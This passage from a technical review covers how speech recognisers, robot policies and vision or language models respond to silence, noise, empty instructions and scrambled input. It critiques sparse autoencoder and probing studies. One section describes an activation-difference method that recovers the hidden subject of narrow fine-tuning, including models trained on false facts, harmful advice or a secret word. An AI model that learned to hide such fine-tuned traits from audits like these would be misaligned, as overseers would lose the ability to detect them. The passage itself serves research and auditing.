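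Reported rates for large-v3 vary with what the researchers count. Wang and colleagues count any output, even a single full stop, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count only the output that remains after the no-speech check. The table also includes Zolkepli's results for room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room.

| Clips | What counts as invented text | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sounds, noise and silence (301,317) | Any letter or number | 40.3% |
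| Room tone (42) | Any word | 61.9% |
| Room tone (42) | Any output | 100% |
| City sounds (8,732) | Any output | 99.97% |
| City sounds (8,732) | Any output left after the no-speech check | 76.1% |

The near-100% figures overstate the problem for readers of transcripts. For 55.2% of the city sounds, Whisper's entire output was the word "so", which is easy to overlook. A whole invented sentence can mislead someone, but only 8.5% of the outputs were longer than five tokens.

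Whisper can also invent text when a recording contains real speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They searched the new transcripts for loops and for phrases from their list of common inventions. At least one of these appeared in 0.3% of transcripts with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with 30 seconds. Adding silence had a similar effect. This agrees with Koenecke's result about pauses, although few pauses in conversation last half a minute.

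### Attention heads and directions in Whisper's decoder

Wang and colleagues tried to find the parts of the decoder responsible for this text. Each layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, components that carry information from one token's position to another. They masked one numbered head at a time, removing its contribution, and reran the model on the city sounds. Masking head 1 cut the rate of invented text by more than 30 percentage points. Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the rate from 99.97% to 24.1%.

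Masking also made Whisper worse at transcribing speech. With the three heads masked, its word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by words spoken) rose from 2.1% to 3.6% on clear audiobook recordings. The researchers then restored the heads and trained only those, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. This version, Calm-Whisper, wrote text for 15.5% of the city sounds and had a word error rate of 2.2% on the audiobook recordings.

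The "three heads" are 96 of the decoder's 640 heads, because the training changed the heads with those numbers in all 32 layers. Heads that share a number in different layers have no built-in connection. Masking heads 1 and 11 together also left more invented text (70.0%) than masking head 1 alone, so the effects of masking are not additive. The heads clearly influence whether Whisper writes text when given noise, but the result doesn't show that the text originates in them.

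Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead looked for directions in the decoder's internal activity. They compared activity for non-speech clips that led to text with activity for non-speech clips that Whisper had correctly rejected, and found the few directions along which the two groups differed most. While Whisper runs, their method removes the part of the activity that lies along those directions:

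h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

where h is the activity at one layer, the rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. If h were the two numbers (3, 4) and B the single direction (1, 0), then α = 1 would give (0, 4) and α = 0.5 would give (1.5, 4). In large-v3, they removed four directions at one late layer.

Applying this to every recording reduced invented text on the city sounds from 76.1% to 0.9%, but Whisper then rejected 10.5% of clear audiobook clips as containing no speech. A gated version applies the change only when the original no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The table compares both approaches on large-v3. The two studies have different starting figures, partly because only the second uses the no-speech check, so each method should be compared with its own baseline.

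| Method | Text on city sounds | Word error rate, clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| *Wang and colleagues' baseline* | 99.97% | 2.1% |
| Three heads masked | 24.1% | 3.6% |
| Three heads trained on noise | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Whole decoder trained on noise | 0.01% | 100% |
| *Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's baseline* | 76.1% | 4.1% |
| Directions removed, gated | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Directions removed, always | 0.9% | 13.0% |

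Removing the directions raises the no-speech probability on noise, so the program discards more transcripts. The method may therefore have little effect on the phrases themselves. Discarded transcripts probably also account for most of the errors the method adds on real speech. The gated version rejected 2.9% of clear speech clips, and every word in a rejected clip counts as an error, so these rejections could explain the entire rise in word errors.

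A simpler remedy is a voice activity detector, a separate program that removes stretches without speech before Whisper runs. When Barański and colleagues tested Whisper alone on speech surrounded by noise, its word error rate was 104.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Adding a detector called Silero lowered it to 8.0%. Deleting loops and a list of common invented phrases from the transcript lowered it to 17.1%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 6.5%. The phrase filter also removed every detected invention, but this was guaranteed because the researchers used the same list to detect them.

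Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that with another detector, text still appeared for 5.2% of non-speech clips on average, compared with 4.1% for their gated method. The detector rejected no audiobook speech, and it seems the better choice for large-v3 when a service can run one. But detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a result in which Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

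### The cost of training for silence

In the table's most extreme result, Wang and colleagues trained the whole decoder only on non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The model stopped producing text for noise but also lost all ability to transcribe speech. Word error rates on audiobooks may not reveal milder versions of this problem, because audiobooks rarely contain someone saying only "thank you".

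Zolkepli tested whether models could transcribe the phrases Whisper often invents when a synthetic voice actually spoke them, using 6,267 clips in 83 languages. Turbo, a smaller version of large-v3, recovered 68.0% of them. A version of turbo that the company Mesolitica had trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio recovered 41.1%. On room tone, the Mesolitica model produced words for 16.7% of clips, compared with 59.5% for turbo. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to avoid writing, not to detect silence. But the Malay training had also badly damaged its accuracy in most other languages, so its low score on the 83-language test can't be attributed to the non-speech audio alone.

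Zolkepli's 33 pairs of models trained from large-v3 allow a cleaner comparison. Both models in each pair learned from non-speech audio with empty transcripts and from some ordinary speech, and one also learned from 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking the commonly invented phrases. Adding these clips improved phrase recovery in 32 pairs. In 31 pairs it also reduced invented text on difficult recordings without speech, even though it lowered the share of silent examples from 77% to 47%.

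This suggests that a model learns more about when to write "thank you" from examples of when to write it and when not to than from noise alone. The gain in recovery is less surprising, since the training and test clips both used synthetic voices. The version Zolkepli presents as the best wrote words on 2.4% of room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, compared with 61.9% and 69.8% for large-v3. Its word error rate on audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its errors in other languages also increased. It still wrote words on 47.8% of the difficult recordings. An otherwise identical version trained without the spoken phrases did so on 15.0%, but recovered only 51.1% of the phrases.

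### Robot policies without a task

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a network that controls a robot. It takes camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction, and returns a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six such policies in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. The arm can perform ten tasks with the same objects, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate.

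The researchers ran each kind of instruction from the same 200 starting arrangements, 20 from each task, with the same random seeds, so only the instruction differed. Every policy received the original instruction, an empty string, "do something" and "xxx". Some policies also received instructions about absent objects ("open the refrigerator door"), impossible actions ("eat the cream cheese") or one of the kitchen's other tasks.

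After every step, a program checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. An episode counted as a "non-start" if the robot completed no task, its gripper touched nothing except possibly the table, and the end of its arm stayed within 5 cm of where it began. The distance rule separates a robot that holds still from one that moves through empty air.

With an empty instruction, the six policies started acting in all 1,200 episodes. Five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

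| Policy | Original task completed, original instruction | Any task completed, empty instruction | Most common task, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 92.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | Bowl on cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | Bowl on plate |
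| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Turn on stove |

SmolVLA touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 episodes but rarely turned it on. It was the weakest policy on ordinary instructions, so it may have been attempting a default task and failing.

The usual benchmark score would have missed most of this activity, because it counts only the task that belongs to the starting arrangement. π0.5 scored 9.0% with an empty instruction. A policy that completed one of ten tasks in 94% of episodes, with no regard to the arrangement's original task, would score about 9.4%, so a score this low doesn't mean the robot did very little.

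The researchers' version of GR00T allows a rough test of the training-average reading, because its last stage of training used 20 demonstrations of each task. If its defaults followed those frequencies, its 126 completed episodes would include about 13 of each task. Instead, it put the wine bottle on the rack 52 times and turned on the stove 45 times. The balanced final stage did not produce balanced defaults, though earlier training could have favoured these two tasks, and some tasks are easier to complete than others. The defaults also varied between runs, as the two GR00T policies had the same outcome in only 47% to 65% of cases when the researchers repeated an arrangement with a new random seed.

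The instruction influenced which task these two policies performed but not whether they moved. When it named another possible task, they completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. When it was impossible, they moved in all 400 episodes and completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0%.

### Three remedies for unwanted movement

The easiest attempted remedy was to add the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. With this addition, no policy produced a non-start, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies apparently processed the sentence as part of a task description. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but there is no obvious reason another would work on a policy trained only on commands to act.

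The second remedy was a gate outside the policy. At the start of an episode, the gate computes the robot's first action chunk twice, once with the given instruction and once with an empty one. If the two chunks differ by no more than the policy's usual random variation, the gate keeps the robot still. For five policies, it did so on at least 96% of empty, neutral and nonsense inputs, while wrongly blocking no more than 5% of real instructions.

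On π0.5, the gate wrongly let through 34.0% of "xxx" episodes and blocked 22.0% of real instructions, mostly from three tasks. One of those tasks was putting the bowl on the plate, which is π0.5's default. A policy that already starts towards the plate without an instruction may hardly change its first movement when asked to do that task, so the gate would treat a valid request as meaningless.

Finally, the researchers replaced 15% of GR00T's training instructions with empty strings, neutral sentences or random letters, and trained it to stay still in response. They repeated the training with three random seeds. In 1,800 test episodes with an empty string, "do something" or "xxx" as the instruction, none of the three versions completed a task, and they almost never touched anything. Their success rate on real instructions stayed above 91%.

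But small movements added up over 300 steps. The share of non-starts was 87.5% to 100% for one version, 1.0% to 57.0% for another and 25.0% to 81.0% for the third, depending on the input. When asked to use an absent object, all three moved in every episode and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a command, but not to check whether a command is possible in the scene.

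Jang and colleagues also considered blocking all movement when the instruction is empty. This works for an empty instruction but not for a meaningless one such as "xxx". Before the policy runs, one version of the GR00T software replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task."

### Removed objects and instructions that policies encode but do not follow

A policy can also attempt a task when the object it needs is missing. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues told a policy to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, but removed the bottle. The arm reached for the bottle's usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed the movement. These are selected examples without a failure rate, so they don't establish how often this happens.

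The arm reaches towards the object's usual position as if the object were there, but this behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network represents the missing object internally.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, examined the internal activity of such policies. They kept the scene unchanged and replaced the object in the instruction with another visible object within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. They also tested two of the policies on real robots in six scenes, where π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T in 94.2%.

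The new instruction had still reached the network. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the requested object from the internal activity at the instruction's tokens, and it was almost always right for both π0.5 and GR00T. This is not very surprising, because the instruction names the object and the probe only has to recover that word, but it shows that fine-tuning had not erased the word from this activity. Fine-tuning did make the activity vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. In one example, a policy asked for barbecue sauce kept its attention on the tomato sauce from the original instruction, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. The researchers do not claim that these internal patterns cause the failure.

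By contrast, Jang and colleagues' GR00T policies followed changed instructions more than 90% of the time. The difference probably lies in the training scenes. Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO-Object, where each scene is normally paired with one target, so a policy can learn the right movement from the image alone. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one kitchen and only the instruction distinguishes them. Jiang and colleagues' other tests fit this explanation. With a random sentence in place of the instruction, GR00T completed the original task in 52.8% of LIBERO-Object trials, but in only 4.0% of LIBERO-Goal trials. Ahmed and colleagues' argument about images applies here with the inputs reversed, because training does little to make a policy use an instruction it can infer from the scene.

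### Examples of doing nothing in the training data

The robots' training data contained no examples in which the right response was to hold still. Each demonstration began with an instruction and ended when the robot finished the task. Some researchers also delete the steps in which the arm is stationary, and Jang and colleagues' version of GR00T learned from data prepared this way.

Whisper may have learned two responses to audio without speech. Its no-speech token is useful only if the model learned to predict it for such audio, so OpenAI's training data must have included examples of this. But outputs such as "thanks for watching" suggest that the data also paired some speechless audio with text. If so, the decoder could have learned to give both responses some probability for similar sounds.

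Models that learn from Whisper's transcripts may be trained on even fewer silent examples. Zolkepli explains that developers of these models usually run Whisper on large amounts of audio, delete transcripts that look invented, and train a new model on the rest. This filtering can also remove the speechless clips that caused the invented text. The new model then has almost no examples whose correct transcript is empty. Developers can prevent this by keeping each speechless clip and replacing its transcript with an empty one.

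### Error rates in everyday use

How often a transcription service or a robot fails in daily use also depends on how often it receives silence, noise or a meaningless instruction, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. Zolkepli gives some idea of the range for transcription by running large-v3 on existing audio collections and counting loops and words written where a voice detector found no speech. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds, 2.9% from recorded meetings, 0.4% from company conference calls and 0.05% from parliamentary speeches. Most speech collections can hide the problem because they consist of segments already cut to contain speech, unlike the recording from a phone left on a table.

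Test sets can also exaggerate the problem. On Zolkepli's difficult recordings, Whisper large-v3 wrote words 99.9% of the time, but Zolkepli had selected those recordings by keeping clips on which large-v3 failed. The figure therefore reflects that selection more than Whisper's behavior on ordinary noise.

The evidence about robots is narrower. All of Jang and colleagues' results come from one simulated kitchen, where none of the tasks were dangerous, and the study did not measure harm. The results don't show how often instructions go missing in real use, whether a person would stop the arm in time, or what the policies would do in an unfamiliar room. Jiang and colleagues' trials show that policies can ignore a changed instruction on real robots, but the trials did not include an empty one.

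None of these studies connected a speech recogniser to a robot. If Whisper transcribed the hum of a fan as "thank you" and the robot received that as its instruction, it would pass a check for empty instructions. Jang and colleagues gave GR00T similar typed sentences, such as "see you later", and it completed a kitchen task in more than 60% of those episodes.

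## Recordings of internal activity on noise, scrambled and unrelated inputs

Researchers can't tell from the text of a mirage whether the model represented a picture internally or only completed familiar phrases, so they also record the model's internal activity. A recording contains hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, and few of them mean anything on their own. The most common tool for interpreting them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

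### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one vector x from a network's residual stream and approximates it as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) is the strength with which x activates it (zero or more), and b is a constant. An SAE usually has far more directions than x has numbers. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, used 49,152 directions for vectors of 768 numbers. Training adjusts the directions and the formula for the strengths to minimise

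‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared term penalises inaccurate copies of x. The sum penalises total strength, which encourages the SAE to use few directions at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Combining (1, 0) at strength 3 with (0, 1) at strength 4 reproduces x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Using (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5 also reproduces x exactly, but the penalty is 5λ, so training favours that solution. If the network produces vectors like (3, 4) whenever it processes an elephant, the direction (0.6, 0.8) comes to represent elephants.

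Researchers often call a direction a concept or a feature, and name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a top-k rule, which keeps only the k strongest directions for each input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a top-k SAE to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Directions learned from noise

Suresh and colleagues ran 1.3 million images of Gaussian noise through a CLIP vision transformer, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. They trained one SAE on the responses of each of its 12 layers, so none of the SAEs was trained on responses to photographs. To name the directions, they then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and, for a random sample of directions, collected the 16 photographs that activated each one most.

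In the early layers, the directions mostly corresponded to textures, such as the weave of a dishrag, or to positions in the picture. By layer 6 there were directions for furry dogs and cheeseburgers, and layer 9 had one for bookshelves. At layer 12, one direction responded to elephants in various poses and another to jack-o'-lanterns.

The study tested the directions for semantic purity and steering. Semantic purity measures how similar the labels of the 16 photographs are. The researchers used CLIP to turn each label into a vector and counted a direction as pure if the average cosine similarity between these vectors was above 0.75 (1 means that they all point the same way). To test steering, they added the direction to the network's activity on 32 neutral images that had not activated it, at a strength they found by searching. A direction passed only if CLIP's top label changed to the direction's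 own label on all 32 images. They report that a very large share of the directions were pure and that a smaller number also passed the steering test, mainly in the early and middle layers.

They also trained a second set of SAEs on noise, with different random starting values. They measured the overlap between the two sets as the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appeared in either set. The overlap was 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. If both SAEs contribute the same number of concepts, an overlap of 35% means that about half of one SAE's concepts also appear in the other, and 14% means about a quarter.

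Suresh and colleagues interpret the dip as "conceptual wandering", in which the middle layers represent many possible contents before the later layers narrow them to a few. But two SAEs can also learn different features from ordinary data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to starting values and training settings among the method's known weaknesses. Without a matching pair of SAEs trained on photographs, the dip can't be attributed to the noise. The training settings also differed between layers, with learning rates up to 100 times apart, which could affect the overlap.

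### Names taken from photographs

From these results, Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers ascribe "distinct, coherent, and causally actionable concepts" to meaningless inputs. However, the directions are named after the photographs that activate them most. For example, noise images might make CLIP's activity vary slightly along a certain direction, reaching strengths of up to 0.1, while elephant photographs reach 5. An SAE trained on the responses to noise could learn that direction because it helps reconstruct them. The 16 photographs that activate it most would then all show elephants, even though no noise image produced a response close to that of an elephant photograph. Suresh and colleagues do not compare how strongly noise and photographs activate each direction.

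Steering has the same limitation. It shows that adding enough of the direction makes later layers favour "elephant", but it doesn't show that noise ever produces that much of it. Random directions would be a useful comparison, because the photographs furthest along any direction in a trained network may have something in common, and adding a large amount of that direction may push other images towards the same label. The purity threshold also needs a comparison, because two unrelated labels may already have fairly similar CLIP vectors.

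A direction can also be active on noise because it is active on everything. An SAE computes each strength from a weighted sum of the network's activity, w·x. If μ is the average activity, this sum splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The part w·μ is the same for every input. If it equals 5 and the other part only varies between −1 and 1, the direction is active for every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives this for SAEs at the start of training. Suresh and colleagues describe the concepts that appear under uncertainty as "input-insensitive", and a constant shift of this kind could explain some of them.

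### Shuffled images and shuffled words

For their scrambling experiments, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on responses to ordinary photographs and web text, then cut photographs into squares and shuffled the squares. They used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, for text and shuffled either single words or blocks of consecutive words. The table shows the average number of active directions at the layer where the effect was largest.

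| Input | Active directions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (CLIP, layer 6) | 966 | |
| Squares 112 pixels wide, shuffled | 974 | +8 |
| Squares 56 pixels wide, shuffled | 987 | +21 |
| Squares 28 pixels wide, shuffled | 1,004 | +38 |
| Ordinary text (Pythia, layer 9) | 68 | |
| Blocks of 30 words, shuffled | 71 | +4 |
| Blocks of 6 words, shuffled | 91 | +24 |
| Blocks of 2 words, shuffled | 130 | +63 |
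| Single words, shuffled | 149 | +81 |

The result is much stronger for text than for images. Shuffling single words more than doubled the count, and the rise was concentrated in layers 7 to 11, whose SAEs all had the same training settings. For images, the largest rise was only 4%, and only layer 6 gained more than about 8 directions. The image SAEs were also barely sparse. They used 966 directions at once, although CLIP's vectors have 768 numbers, so 768 suitable directions would be enough to reproduce any vector exactly. The penalty λ ranged from less than a billionth to 0.4 across layers, which makes the image layers hard to compare.

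This version of CLIP divides a picture into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide, and none of the three sizes of shuffled square lines up with that grid. With 28-pixel squares, all 49 patches contain a seam where unrelated pieces of the photograph meet. With 56-pixel squares, 33 patches contain one, and with 112-pixel squares, 13 do. The number of extra active directions falls similarly, from 38 to 21 to 8. The seams alone might explain most of the trend, since each one adds an edge that wasn't in the photograph. Shuffling 32-pixel squares would scramble the picture without cutting through any patch.

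A more general objection, which also applies to text, is that an SAE trained on ordinary inputs is itself working out of distribution when the input is scrambled. In the earlier example, the SAE had learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) because vectors like (3, 4) were common. If scrambling turns the vector into (4, 3), the exact copy with the lowest sparsity penalty is 3.75 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.75 × (1, 0). The number of active directions rises from one to two because the SAE has no single direction for the new vector, even though that vector is the same length as the old one and need not contain more meaning.

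Poor reconstruction would be a warning sign, but the study doesn't report how well the SAEs reconstructed activity on scrambled inputs. On ordinary inputs, they reproduced about 99% of the variation at CLIP's layer 6 and 81% at Pythia's layer 9. A top-k SAE can't have more than k active directions, so the mismatch would have to appear as a larger reconstruction error rather than as more active directions.

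*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found a similar rise in Llama 3.1 8B when typos were added to its input text. The number of different active directions grew almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. The paper treats this number as an estimate of how long a description the model needs for an input, and therefore as a measure of the input's distance from the training data. The evidence fits this claim better than the stronger claim that the model perceives extra concepts. Some of the rise may come from length, because a misspelled word often splits into more tokens and the count covers the whole text.

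These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that corruption weakens a network's later activity until the biases dominate. Activity could become both weaker and more scattered. A count of active directions ignores their strength, so ten directions at a strength of 0.1 raise the count more than one direction at a strength of 5.

### From prompt activity to unfaithful summaries

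Suresh and colleagues next tested whether a model's internal activity on a prompt predicts errors in its reply. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (unfaithful). For each article, they recorded the highest strength of every direction in an SAE. They then fitted a linear model to predict the summary's score from these strengths.

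The best predictions came from layer 11 and accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.271) on articles that the linear model had not been fitted to. They correctly placed a summary above or below the median score 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions of the score from layer 18 were no better than chance.

The researchers then picked the ten directions, out of 16,384, that mattered most to the predictions at layer 11, and set them to zero while Gemma read the article. In the worst quarter of summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary gave a completion date, never mentioned in the article, for a review of care in Wales, and the new summary left it out. An average of 0.72 is far from elimination, although Mila, the institute where the researchers work, describes this in *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them* as a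 method to "detect and eliminate hallucinations".

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the ten directions. The researchers chose these 252 summaries because they scored worst. Almost any disturbance would make Gemma write a different summary, and new summaries of the same articles would probably score better on average than these did. Setting ten random directions to zero for the same articles would show how much of the improvement this explains.

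The articles were also ordinary text, neither noisy nor scrambled. Some articles are harder to summarise than others, and the SAE may have captured their length or subject. It could then predict errors even if Gemma had not imposed false concepts on its input. A more direct test used the number of active directions at CLIP's layer 6 to predict whether CLIP would mislabel a photograph. The AUROC was only about 65% for ordinary photographs and 61% for shuffled ones.

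### Tests on random networks and random directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether interpretable directions show that a network has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote an explanation of each direction from the texts that activated it. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the direction.

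For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions were similar. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to a single word, which is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also found that directions in the random networks usually responded to one or a few different tokens, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. The automated scores did not reflect this difference. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks.

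A control test with noise replaced every token's vector in the trained model with fresh random numbers each time the token appeared. The explanation scores fell almost to chance, because no explanation in terms of words can work if a word never has the same vector twice. In a separate experiment, a small random network turned Gaussian noise into activity that an SAE could reconstruct using fewer directions than it needed for the noise itself. Some of the structure in CLIP's responses to noise could therefore come from its architecture alone.

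Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) random. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the SAE's directions were random and fixed, and training could only adjust how the SAE used them. In a looser version, training could also change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

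In the main comparison, the looser version scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. But a cosine limit of 0.8 still lets the directions change a lot. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, while a direction within the limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned. The SAEs with completely fixed directions are a better test of randomness. They did clearly worse on some measures, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs of the same type. When single directions were used to classify texts, though, the fixed random directions could match the trained ones, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both.

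Their other experiment used artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. Four kinds of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most frequent ones, while the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well from directions the network does not use.

Better measures exist for CLIP. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activity, using pictures with detailed labels. Some common measures barely separated the three or ranked them inconsistently. Scores based on matching directions to the labelled concepts were much lower for the untrained SAE and the random activity, as they should be.

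### Missing controls

| Finding by Suresh and colleagues | Check they ran | Comparison that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from noise have clear names | Second SAE with a new random start | Random directions, and an untrained CLIP |
| Adding a direction changes CLIP's label | 32 neutral images | Random directions at similar strengths |
| Scrambling activates more directions | Several degrees of scrambling, in images and text | Copying error on scrambled inputs |
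| Suppressing ten directions improves summaries | Kept the SAE's copying errors in place, so they could not cause the change | Ten random directions |

The comparison with an untrained network matters most for the early layers, where a direction for rough textures may need no learning. A random network is unlikely to group elephants across poses and backgrounds, so the elephant direction at layer 12 very probably reflects something CLIP learned. How noise affects this direction is still unknown, but researchers could find out by measuring how strongly it responds to noise, to elephants and to photographs of other things. The claim that CLIP imposes meaning on noise would be hard to dispute if noise often activated the direction as strongly as elephants do, but there would be little effect to explain if noise activated it no more than the other photographs do.

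Researchers could train an SAE on a mixture of ordinary and scrambled examples, check that it reconstructs both equally well, and count the active directions again. A higher count for scrambled inputs would then reflect the transformer rather than the SAE. Even so, a shuffled paragraph might take more directions to describe accurately, because its neighbouring words are less related.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

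A different method subtracts the activity of one model from that of another, which removes most of what the input contributes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and recorded the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed

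δⱼ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before)

Changes that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out in this average. If they were independent across texts, averaging 10,000 of them would shrink them by a factor of 100. A change that fine-tuning makes on every text stays at full size.

The researchers interpreted the difference in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt designed to make a model name whatever a vector represents, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only sequences of numbers. For this model, the prompt method's top tokens included "cat", followed by "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

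Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts or harmful advice, and others played a guessing game with a secret word. GPT-5 then tried to identify the subject of each model's fine-tuning. It found the general subject for 91% of them when it had the difference readings and five questions to the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no readings.

This study also tested whether the difference affects the model's behaviour. The researchers replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along the difference with the original model's value. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. Predictions on unrelated text improved in two models and became slightly worse in the third. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with differences between the original model's activity at random pairs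 of tokens, and the effects were close to zero. Suresh and colleagues' steering experiments lack a baseline of this kind.

The explanation resembles the one for the optimal constant solution. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by representing baking all the time, so the shift appears even on unrelated text. Later positions in the text generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, perhaps because the model has more text to work with by then.

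Results from mixing other data into the fine-tuning support this account. Adding one unrelated example for every ten on the subject weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer identify the subject reliably, though some of the fine-tuned models also learned the intended facts less well. Fine-tuning on varied chat data left little or no trace. The method therefore reveals narrow training. It recovers the subject of the latest training data, and that data can be false, as it was for several of these models, which had learned invented facts about baking cakes.

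### Probes for mirage answers

In June 2026, Ben-Levi and colleagues used recordings of internal activity to study mirages in vision-language models. They asked whether the activity behind an answer about a real image shows that the model would have given the same answer without the image.

Their main tests used two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, which answered questions with and without the image. The researchers labelled an answer given with the image as "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer or expressed uncertainty about the missing picture. They left out the remaining cases as ambiguous.

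A probe trained on such labels might only learn to recognise certain topics. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and kept the cases where one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another did not. Each pair then had the same image and nearly the same question. They trained linear probes on the internal activity and, for comparison, a simple text classifier on the words of the answers. Random guessing would be right half the time.

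| Benchmark | Ovis, probe | Ovis, text only | Qwen, probe | Qwen, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes beat the text classifier in every case, which is some evidence that the activity contains information beyond the wording. The margin is convincing on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, but only 1.3 points for Ovis on MedXpertQA. Probes on individual attention components sometimes did better, reaching 81% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. But these figures are the best test results among all components at all layers, and the highest of many results is usually partly due to luck.

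Another type of probe used the difference between the activity with the image and without it, and was correct up to 98.3% of the time. However, the labels come from the same comparison. An answer counts as non-mirage-like only if the model's reply without the image mentioned a problem, and the recordings include the activity while the model wrote that reply. The probe may only need to detect that one of the two replies was a refusal.

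Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. In "textual bias", the model answers from the question alone. In a "spurious image", it builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. They suspect that spurious images are common in VQA-RAD, where the questions reveal little. To measure how much a question reveals, they compared the model's probability for the correct answer after the real question with its probability after the bare prompt "What is the answer?":

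log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | bare prompt)

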